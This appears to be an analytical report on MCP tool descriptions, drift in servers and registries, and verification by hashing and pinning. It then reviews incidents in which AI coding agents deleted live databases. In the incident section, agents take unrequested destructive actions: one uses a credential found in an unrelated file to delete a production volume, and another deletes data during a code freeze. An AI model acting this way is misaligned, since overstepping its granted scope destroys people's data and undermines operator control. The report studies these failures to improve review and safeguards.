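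An inconsistency may also be harmless. Shi and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that records which city the user asked about, perhaps to make recommendations later. Their definition counts this as an undeclared effect, although a web request that did the same could still count as safe. Such a record might matter a great deal to a hospital but not to someone reviewing a refund script. The 9.93 percent therefore measures how often descriptions are incomplete or wrong, and the share that would cause damage is unknown.

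An earlier study, MCPDiff, covered 10,240 servers and graded how well each tool's description agreed with the code on a four-level scale. According to Shi and colleagues, it concentrated on behaviour that the code contains but the description omits. This question is narrower, but it matters most to someone deciding whether a script could do unexpected harm.

Both studies depend on published source code. A company that hosts its own server may not publish its code, and an operator may run a different version from the published one. Even with the right code, the comparison stops at the next external call. If an open-source MCP server offers a `refund` tool that forwards each request to a payment company, DCIChecker could confirm that the code sends a refund request as described, but it could not find the webhook that reopens the invoice, because that is part of the payment company's system.

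### Testing a claim by running the operation

Researchers were checking claims about repeatability well before MCP existed. Infrastructure scripts, which install software and configure machines, are supposed to be idempotent so that administrators can safely run them again. Hummer, Rosenberg and colleagues tested this property in *Testing Idempotence for Infrastructure as Code* (2013). Hummer also co-wrote a 2016 follow-up on whether such scripts reliably converge, or bring a machine to the intended state. The survey *Where Are The Gaps?* (2018) lists both papers.

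*Rehearsal* (2015) replaced trial runs with a proof for scripts written in Puppet, a configuration language. It treats a script as a function e on the state of the machine and checks whether

```
e ≡ e; e
```

where `e; e` means running the script twice. This is the equation f(f(s)) = f(s) again, for every possible starting state. A script that writes a settings file passes, while one that adds a line to the end of the file each time fails. Rehearsal first has to establish that the script is deterministic, because Puppet may run some steps in any order. If different orders gave different results, a check of one order would prove nothing about the others.

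Rehearsal's proof relies on a model of what each step does to the machine. Nobody outside a payment company has such a model of its refund operation, so the script's author can only test examples. In the company's test environment, the author can create a $120 charge, refund it twice and see whether the second request changes anything. The author can also test a read-only hint by comparing the account's records before and after a lookup.

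Testing can disprove a claim about a tool, but it can't confirm the claim for arguments and states that the developer didn't try. A developer who tests only full refunds could set `idempotentHint` to true in good faith, and the first repeated request for a partial refund would show that the setting is wrong.

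## How often deployed tools and services change

When a developer tests the refund tool, the result shows how the tool behaved that day. The payment company could release new code that evening. This matters little for a script that runs four hours after its review, but it matters more if a company saves an approved script and runs it every night for months. In 2026, several researchers measured how quickly MCP servers change.

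Four things can change while the refund script stays the same:

| What changes | Example | What the script does |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The payment server stops answering | Stops with an error |
| Tool definition | `refund` now requires a reason | Stops at the first refund |
| Server behaviour | `list_charges` starts returning the newest charge first | Refunds the original charge |
| Data | The customer adds an $80 purchase to the invoice | Refunds the purchase as well |

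A missing server or a new required input usually causes an error, but changes in behaviour or data often don't, and are harder to measure from outside.

### Servers that stop working

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, tested the availability of 1,869 remote MCP servers every week for three months. They found the servers by searching Smithery, a site that hosts MCP servers, for terms such as "browser-automation". The share of valid servers fell from 72.7 percent in week 1 to 52.0 percent in week 12, a net loss of about 3 percent of the working servers per week.

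The most common errors behind the decline were status 400 (bad request) and 500 (internal server error). The researchers attribute both to updates that left parts of a server incompatible with each other. A running server can also return a 400 because it no longer accepts the tester's request, so changed interfaces may explain some of these failures. More than a quarter of the servers failed in the first week, which suggests that many had no active maintainer. Servers run by a payment company with paying customers should fail much less often.

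### Changed definitions, for agents and for scripts

Liu and colleagues also compared 9,273 versions of 515 servers that developers published through npm. Between a server's earliest version and its latest, developers modified 32.5 percent of the original tools and removed another 22.1 percent. One server's history may cover a few weeks and another's more than a year, so these figures aren't rates. The most frequent changes were new tools and edited descriptions. On the remote servers, developers more often edited the descriptions of individual inputs or added optional inputs, neither of which should break an existing call.

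To test how agents cope, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 revise the code of 123 servers in up to five rounds. Each round made one kind of change, such as adding a tool or rewriting a description, and was supposed to keep existing functions working. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. After five rounds, GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 7.22 to 6.18, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 7.15 to 6.77. Two of the weakest models, which scored below 4 from the start, didn't decline.

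Some of these results would be reversed for an approved script. An agent reads the definitions again for each task, and new tools lowered its score the most, by almost one point on average. Removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13 points, because the revision moved the tool's function to another tool, where the agent could find it. A script never reads the definitions, so a new tool doesn't affect it, but it fails if someone removes a tool that it calls.

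In one task, an agent had to find all morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. It originally passed the city names to the ticket tool and got the full list. After the tool's description was revised to mention that the agent could look up station codes with another tool, the agent did so, searched between only two stations and missed the other trains. A script written before the revision would have kept passing the city names, which the new definition still allowed.

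The revisions in this experiment were artificial. Liu and colleagues also ran 86 tasks on older, real versions of 50 servers, where GPT-5.4 scored 6.63, compared with 7.56 on the current versions. They take this to confirm that real changes cause the same problems. But the older versions may have lacked features that the tasks needed, so the comparison is weak evidence about what happens when a server is updated.

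### What the public registry records

Kraishan (2026) examined the official MCP registry in *Same Name, Different Server*. The August 2026 snapshot contained 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Kraishan compared the descriptions, software packages and remote addresses of successive versions of each of these 8,900 servers.

Just over half of the 8,900 servers had changed at least one of these. In 40.6 percent, at least one change was silent, which means the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. Most of these servers had edited their descriptions, and an edit might only correct a spelling mistake. More seriously, 370 servers (4.2 percent) kept their registry name but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move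 from a takeover.

All these percentages exclude servers with only one version. Across the whole registry, about 17 percent of servers had a silent change and 1.7 percent moved to another host. The records go back at most eleven months, and the time between versions varies, so none of the figures is a monthly or yearly rate.

According to the Model Context Protocol's registry documentation, developers can't edit a version's record after publishing it. A platform that stores the record it reviewed will therefore keep using the old address. A platform that looks up the latest version before each run will switch to the new address, and in the refund example it could send the company's payment token to a host that nobody has approved.

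None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, because the format has no field for one. If a developer made `reason` a required input of `refund`, the registry entry could stay the same. Kraishan didn't contact any servers, so the census also provides no evidence about their availability, behaviour or data.

### Why past changes are a poor guide to what needs rechecking

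*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracks the same registry through 120 snapshots taken between 30 April and 28 July 2026. For each of 19,099 servers, Bharti computed one hash of the whole registry entry and another of its description. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the text changes. This method measures actual rates of change, but only in the registry's text, so a new version number counts as a changed entry even if the tools are identical.

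On a typical day, 1.465 percent of entries changed. Over 30 days, 11.87 percent changed at least once, and over 89 days about 19 percent did, though the 89-day figure relies on a few early groups of servers. Descriptions changed less often, with 3.32 percent changing over 30 days.

The changes were concentrated in a small number of servers. Among servers that appeared in at least ten intervals between snapshots, three-quarters never changed, while the most active 5 percent produced 61 percent of all changes. Even so, rechecking only the servers that had changed most often would have missed most of those that changed later. Bharti ranked servers by their changes in an early period. The top 5 percent included 26 to 29 percent of the older servers whose entries changed later, and only 13 to 17 percent of all servers that changed later.

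New servers explain part of the shortfall. About half of the servers that later changed had joined the registry after Bharti made the ranking, so they had no history, and new servers change more often than old ones. For descriptions, there was also too little history, because only 5 percent of servers had changed theirs before, which left no basis for ranking the other 95 percent.

Bharti, who runs a commercial scanner for MCP servers, recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and checking the whole registry periodically. This is easier for the owner of a single script, since a script that uses ten tools needs only ten comparisons, which a program can make before every run.

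### The chance that one of ten tools changes

Suppose a script uses ten tools from ten different servers. If each server's entry changes with probability p between review and execution, and the ten change independently, the chance that at least one changes is

```
1 − (1 − p)^10
```

Bharti's rates give these results:

| Time between review and execution | Chance for one server | Chance for at least one of ten |
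|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.465% | 13.7% |
| 30 days | 11.87% | 71.7% |
| 30 days, description only | 3.32% | 28.7% |

The 30-day rate has to be measured over 30 days. Compounding the daily rate gives 1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30, or 35.8 percent for one server, about three times the measured share. The formula assumes that every server has the same chance of changing each day, regardless of earlier changes, but many changes happen to servers that already changed earlier in the month. With the compounded figure, the chance that at least one of ten tools changes within 30 days would be almost 99 percent.

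The result also depends on the assumption that the tools change independently. If all ten tools came from one server, they would share a single registry entry, and the 30-day chance would be 11.87 percent. For tools from the same publisher, the chance is probably between that figure and the one for independent tools, because a publisher may update several servers together.

The choice of tools also makes a large difference. Among servers present from the start of Bharti's study, 31.2 percent of those that changed in the first half changed again in the second, which lasted about a month, compared with 4.4 percent of those that had not changed. At these rates, the chance of at least one change in a month would be 98 percent for ten servers that had changed before and 36 percent for ten that had not. Past changes can therefore help a developer choose stable tools, even though they are a poor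 way to find every change in the registry.

All these percentages describe registry entries, which are a proxy for the tools themselves. Many changes to an entry would not affect a script. A server's code can also change while its entry stays the same, and the calculation omits these changes.

### Identical requests over eleven weeks

Observing a tool's behaviour requires calling it. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) called 59 read-only tools on 16 MCP servers, all installed at fixed versions. They recorded the replies to a set of requests, then sent the same requests eleven more times over 77 days. They ignored fields such as timestamps, which differ on every call, and sent each request three times at the start to see how much a tool's replies normally varied.

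Within a day, the replies of four tools had changed by more than their normal variation. Three of the tools belonged to a weather server, and their replies changed with the weather. The fourth recommended pages from Amazon's documentation. Its replies differed slightly from the originals after one day and completely after 55 days, although the server's version never changed. The researchers traced this to the online service behind the tool but couldn't identify the cause.

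By day 22, three more tools had changed. The researchers had reinstalled some servers at the same versions, but the servers used a shared input-checking library whose version wasn't pinned. The reinstallation seems to have brought in a different release, which worded its error messages differently. A change like this could break a script that searches error messages for a particular phrase, such as "already refunded".

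These seven tools are about 12 percent of the sample, but the sample is small, and the researchers chose well-known servers that needed no password. A single weather server accounts for three of the seven changes. A changed reply also doesn't show whether the server's code or its data changed. With the weather, the change is obviously in the data, but a shorter list of charges could mean that someone deleted a charge or that the server now leaves out refunded ones.

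Comparing replies can also miss a change. Suppose a change affects a share φ of possible inputs, and a program tries m inputs at random. The chance that at least one of them reveals it is

```
1 − (1 − φ)^m
```

If a change affects one input in twenty, 32 test requests detect it about 81 percent of the time. Sending more requests doesn't help if none of them can reach the affected inputs.

The researchers secretly replaced some tools with altered copies that had the same definitions. An agent attempted 16 tasks with these tools and received at least one wrong value in 15 of them. When a program first compared the tools' replies to test requests with recorded replies, the number of affected tasks fell to 9. The remaining wrong values came from two tools whose test requests never touched the altered part. The agent received full marks for task success either way, so the benchmark score did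 not reveal the wrong values. A script would be just as exposed, since it passes on whatever values it receives.

### Web APIs and cloud infrastructure

Services that programs depended on were changing long before MCP. Some early tests of language models had them call real web APIs, and according to Liu and colleagues, the results were unstable because providers kept changing or withdrawing the APIs. StableToolBench, a benchmark from 2024, addresses this by answering from saved replies, so the same request always gets the same result. Researchers still use it in 2026. Chen and colleagues built part of their benchmark on it and found 3,493 tools with at least four usable saved replies.

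Recorded replies keep a test repeatable, but they only show how the API behaved at the time of recording. A refund script tested only against recorded replies could keep passing even after the live payment service had started to reject its requests.

Other research covers ways to detect such changes or reduce their effects. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a literature review, includes work on protecting client programs as web services evolve. It also includes AutoGuard, a tool that uses a web service's source code to report breaking changes. A service's provider can use a tool like this before a release, but its customers usually can't.

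In cloud infrastructure, "drift" means differences between the servers and settings a company has described in its files and those it is running. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, cites a 2024 report in which the company Firefly said that two-thirds of organisations see drift every week. This suggests that drift is normal, but we can infer little from it about any particular server, because an organisation with thousands of resources is counted even if only one of them drifts.

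Many of these changes are deliberate. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025), which draws on interviews with a major cloud provider, describes engineers who make emergency repairs or adjust performance settings by hand and never copy the change into the files. Automatic scaling also changes settings. *RIVA* (2026) notes that an inconsistent provider API can create a resource with missing or incorrect settings without reporting an error. A script that assumes the files are correct could then change a server whose settings differ from what its reviewer expected.

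A check that stops for every difference would stop too often. Bhagvanthakur made 62 changes in a test environment with 847 resources, and 34 of them imitated automatic scaling, which is harmless in most cases. Only 8 affected security. Rules that ranked changes by severity reduced the alerts from 62 to 17 and kept 7 of the 8 security changes. The test suggests that a script should check only the settings it relies on, but it doesn't show how often real infrastructure drifts, because Bhagvanthakur chose the changes.

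### What pinning and hashing guarantee

A company can protect a script from some of these changes by pinning a version or comparing hashes, but each precaution covers only part of what the script relies on.

| Precaution | What it fixes or detects | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Install a fixed version of an MCP server | The server's own code, if the package source never replaces a release | Libraries without a fixed version, and outside services |
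| Fix and fingerprint every library as well | All the installed code | Outside services that the code calls |
| Store a hash of the tool definition | Any change to the definition's text | The code behind the definition |
| Store the server's address | A move to another host | The code running at that address |
| Name an API version in each request | The interface that the provider promises for that version | The provider's code and data |

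Fixing the version of every library would probably have kept the error messages in the ProbeID study from changing. It would not have helped with the documentation tool, because the installed program only passes each request to an online service.

A program can store the hash of `refund`'s definition at review and compute it again just before the run. If the two differ, the script should stop and go back to the reviewer. The text must be prepared the same way for both hashes. Bharti once found 781 apparently outdated records, but 34 were false alarms because one program had removed spaces from the ends of the text before hashing and the other hadn't.

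Matching hashes show that the payment company still publishes the same definition. The company writes that text separately from the code that issues refunds, so it can change the code without changing the definition. For example, its server could start deducting a fee from every refund while the definition's hash stayed the same.

A customer can't pin the code on a hosted server, just as with any other remote service. Some providers let callers specify an API version, which is a useful promise about inputs and outputs. But the provider can still fix a bug, change a fraud rule or replace a database without changing the version name.

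For hosted tools that only read data, a program can repeat a few known requests before each run and compare the replies with those from the review. For the refund script, it could list the charges on an old, closed invoice and check that they still arrive oldest first. It can't test `refund` this way without moving money. Chen and colleagues tested tools that write data in a sandbox reset between tests. The closest equivalent for a customer is the payment company's test environment, which may differ from the live service.

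## Incidents in which a call did more than its text suggested

A test environment protects live data only if the calls are sent to it. In several incidents in 2025 and 2026, AI agents deleted live databases, in some cases because they treated live data as disposable. The best-documented case involves PocketOS, a small company that provides reservation and payment software to car rental businesses, and Railway, the cloud provider that hosted its database.

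### One call to Railway

In April 2026, a coding agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Jer Crane, the company's founder, says that nobody had asked for a deletion. The agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a request containing this operation:

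```
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

The text shows that the call deletes one volume, identified by its ID. It doesn't show that the volume held the production database, that deleting it would also delete the backups, or that Railway would act immediately. It also doesn't show what the token allowed. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could also delete volumes.

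The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday 24 April, though reports disagree. In a post published on Saturday 25 April, Crane wrote that it had happened the previous afternoon. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also give 24 April. ABC News called Sunday "the day after the initial incident", which would put the deletion on Saturday, probably because its reporter confused the date of the post with that of the deletion.

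The most recent backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Restoring the old backup left newer customers without accounts in the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

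### The founder's account and Railway's

Railway published its account on 28 April in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, also gave a statement to ABC News, which appears in Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Both sides agree on the request that the agent sent and that Railway eventually recovered the data, but they disagree about most of the surrounding circumstances.

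| Question | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Why could the token delete a volume? | Every token has full authority | Narrower tokens existed, but the easiest choice gave access to the whole account |
| What happened to the backups? | Railway kept them in the volume, so they went with it | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps off-site copies |
| What was wrong with the call? | The API asks for no confirmation before deleting production data | The agent used a "legacy endpoint" without the dashboard's 48-hour delay |
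| How long did recovery take? | Over 30 hours passed without an answer | 30 minutes from contact with Crane |

Crane overstated the problem with the token. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one project. A project token can be limited to a single environment, and one restricted to staging would probably have prevented the loss. But none of the three types is limited to particular operations, so Crane couldn't have chosen a token that only managed domains. Railway does offer finer permissions for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

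Crane had good reason to think the backups were gone. Railway's documentation page *Backups* includes the warning "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab explains that the call triggered a cascading delete, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He doesn't say whether the recovered data came from those backups or from the off-site copies that Railway keeps in case a data centre fails. Either way, the customer had no way to see that a recent copy still existed.

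A reviewer who looked up the volume deletion call would have found an ordinary, supported operation. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* listed it alongside creating and renaming volumes, with no indication that it was outdated. Abdelwahab writes that the API had always run authenticated requests immediately, and that customers' deployment scripts relied on this. The phrase "legacy endpoint" may fairly describe Railway's internal code, but it misleadingly suggests that the agent found an obsolete route that customers were not supposed to use.

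The two recovery times are compatible because they start at different moments. Crane's 30 hours run from the deletion to his post, and Cooper's 30 minutes run from when the two men got in touch. Crane later confirmed the shorter figure and praised Cooper for acting quickly. Leib reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, while Tom's Hardware (2026) shows his post with Monday's date. Time zones could explain the difference.

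### What the agent's "confession" shows

Crane then asked the agent why it had made the deletion. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane treats this reply as an admission on the record, and some news reports put it in their headlines.

The reply is weak evidence of what caused the call. The language model generated it after the event, in response to an angry question, from a conversation that already contained the rules and the bad outcome. An apology listing broken rules was likely whatever led to the call. Some of the reply's claims can be checked. A log of the session would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation, though it could not confirm that the agent "guessed".

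Neither side says whether the agent targeted the wrong volume or targeted the right one and deleted more than it expected. The agent wrote that it hadn't checked whether the volume's ID was shared across environments. Railway's guide distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which it describes as a "volume in a specific environment", and `volumeDelete` takes the ID of the volume. One ID could therefore cover both staging and production. Abdelwahab calls the target simply "a production volume", which doesn't settle the question.

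### The same request before and after April

Another Railway customer had lost data through the same operation eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) reported that a database had two volumes attached at the same location and wouldn't start. The customer deleted one of them through the API, and it turned out to hold the production data. The post doesn't mention an AI agent, and a person could easily make this mistake, since the two requests would differ only in a long ID.

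The customer asked whether Railway had any snapshot from before the deletion. An employee replied that the API deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery window in the documentation applies only to the dashboard. The thread records no recovery. Two weeks later, Abdelwahab wrote that Railway keeps off-site backups for all customers, whether or not they set up their own. Neither source explains why those backups helped PocketOS and not this customer, and a reviewer couldn't have counted on them.

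Railway then changed what the call does. From that week, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), API deletions also wait 48 hours, during which the customer can undo them. The request stayed the same, so old scripts gained this protection without edits.

The change also confused a customer, meirelon, who reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the call returned `true` but the volume still appeared in every list. After trying again in several ways, including attaching the volume to a new service first, meirelon concluded that deletion was broken. Railway answered that the original call had worked and that the volume would stay visible until the 48 hours were over. A script that lists volumes to confirm a deletion would make the same mistake. Before the change, a volume that was still listed would have been good evidence that the deletion had failed.

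### Live databases in place of disposable ones

In July 2026, a developer lost a database to a command that sounds as if it only compares things. The developer's Reddit post, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), gives few details. It says that they tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and that within ten minutes it had "wiped my entire database".

The fullest report is in Russian, by Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The title quotes the agent's message that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame. The developer had connected the agent, running on Claude Opus 5, directly to a live database at Supabase, a hosting company. The agent had permission to run commands and repair the database's structure. It used Prisma, a tool for managing such structures, and ran a command of roughly this form:

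```
prisma migrate diff --from-migrations prisma/migrations --shadow-database-url "$DATABASE_URL" ...
```

`migrate diff` finds the differences between two versions of a database's structure. When one version exists only as a folder of past changes, Prisma replays them in a separate, disposable database called the shadow database, which it empties at the start of each run. The agent supplied the address of the production database as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the production database and began to rebuild it from an outdated folder.

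All 22 tables were affected, and two disappeared entirely because the outdated folder had no record of them. The losses included user accounts, reviews and about 130 entries describing software tools. It was a personal project, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources. The incident database dates the loss to 28 July. One of the reports it collects gives early August, which must be wrong because Antipov's article appeared on 30 July.

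Madden (2026), an engineer at Prisma, blames such losses on the tool more than the agent in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. Prisma normally creates and deletes the shadow database itself, but many hosting companies don't allow this, so developers have to supply an address by hand, and there is no confirmation step. Madden also mentions an agent that dropped 87 tables after being asked to change one field, because a settings file pointed to the production database. In such a case, the command can be correct for the test database because the address is in another file.

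Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had reached real organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations, a similar confusion between a test and the outside world.

### A missing record and an unenforced freeze

Early in 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the live system behind the DataTalks.Club courses while using Claude Code to update a new website. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent destroyed the network, the services and a database with years of course data. According to Fortune, a small setup mistake on a new laptop caused the tool to misidentify what was real and what it could safely delete.

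The mistake was reportedly a missing Terraform state file, though that detail is less certain than the loss itself. Without this file, which records the existing infrastructure, Terraform treats running servers as if they didn't exist and plans to create them again, which results in duplicates. This is consistent with Fortune's account, in which the agent was trying to clean up duplicates. A cleanup command such as `terraform destroy` deletes whatever the state file lists, without naming any servers, so the same command can remove a few spare copies or a whole company's systems.

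In July 2025, an agent made by the coding platform Replit deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the system. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that the agent called this a "catastrophic failure on my part". The agent's credential evidently still allowed the deletion. An announced freeze, like a withdrawn approval, may not be recorded in the system that carries out the call.

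### Would a careful reader have stopped the call?

None of these reports describes a reviewer who read the call and approved it, so the table lists what a careful reader could have seen in each call and what else they would have needed to know.

| Hidden factor | Case | What the reader could see | What the reader also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the credential | PocketOS | A deletion that the task didn't call for | The token covers the whole account |
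| Scope of the credential | Replit | A change to live data, if the command named the database | A freeze is in force, and the credential doesn't enforce it |
| Identity of the target | The July database | A comparison that uses a shadow database | The address is the production database, and Prisma empties it |
| Identity of the target | The customer with two volumes | The deletion of one volume | Which ID belongs to the production data |
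| Missing state | DataTalks.Club | A cleanup command | What Terraform's record lists as its own |
| Server behaviour | Railway's API | The deletion of a volume | Whether it can be undone, and whether the backups go too |

In the PocketOS case, a reader could have objected to the call without knowing any hidden fact, because a credential mismatch in staging is no reason to delete storage. If the call had been part of a script, the reader might also have noticed that its token came from an unrelated file. The lack of review mattered at least as much here as the opacity of the call.

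A reader who believed that the volume was a disposable staging copy might still have approved. One extra query would have helped, because Railway's API can list a project's volumes and report each instance's environment. The script could make this query itself and stop if any instance is in production. The reader would also have needed the warning about backups, which was on a separate page of the documentation. A reader who found only the description of the 48-hour window would have been wrongly reassured, because the window didn't apply to the API.

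The July command is the hardest to catch because nothing in it mentions deletion and `diff` sounds like a preview. The reader would have to know what Prisma does to a shadow database and look up the address behind `$DATABASE_URL`. According to Prisma's reference pages, version 7 removed the `--shadow-database-url` option and developers now put the address in a configuration setting, so the command in a script contains even less of what the reader needs.

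Terraform's preview would have been the best source of information in the DataTalks.Club incident. It lists every object Terraform is about to delete. A reader who recognised the production database in that list could have stopped the run, but someone who expected duplicates and saw only technical names might have let it continue.

Software can do some of this checking. In Prisma 8, each database carries a marker that records the version of its structure. Like a conditional request, a migration (a planned change to that structure) won't run if the marker doesn't match the version it starts from. Madden writes that this stops a migration sent to the wrong address, but it does so only if the two databases are at different versions. If test and production have the same structure, the marker matches both. To catch the mistake then, a script has to check something that differs between them, such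 as a name or an ID.

### How much weight the reports can bear

Most of the detailed accounts come from people with something to gain or lose. Crane had already contacted lawyers when he published his post. Railway was defending its product, and Abdelwahab's article also recommends the company's agent tools. He writes that with Railway's MCP server "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue", because the list of tools is fixed, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong volume. Madden's article promotes a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database.

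News reports on PocketOS mostly repeat Crane's post, and those on the July loss mostly repeat one Reddit thread, so they add less confirmation than their number suggests. Leib's article also mistakenly describes Cursor as Railway's product. The most reliable facts about PocketOS are those that both Crane and Railway give, such as the request itself and the immediate deletion.

The incidents also don't show how often such losses happen. Nobody has counted the agent sessions in which a database came to no harm, and people rarely write about them, so these six or seven stories could come from thousands of sessions or from hundreds of millions. Small losses and those that companies preferred to keep quiet are missing too.

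The agents in these cases mostly chose their commands as they worked, and their users saw the results afterwards. PocketOS's agent searched for a token mid-task, which a script approved in advance couldn't do unless the search was written into it. But the services would have behaved the same way for an approved script. Railway's API would have deleted the same volume for a script with the same token, and Prisma would have emptied the same database.
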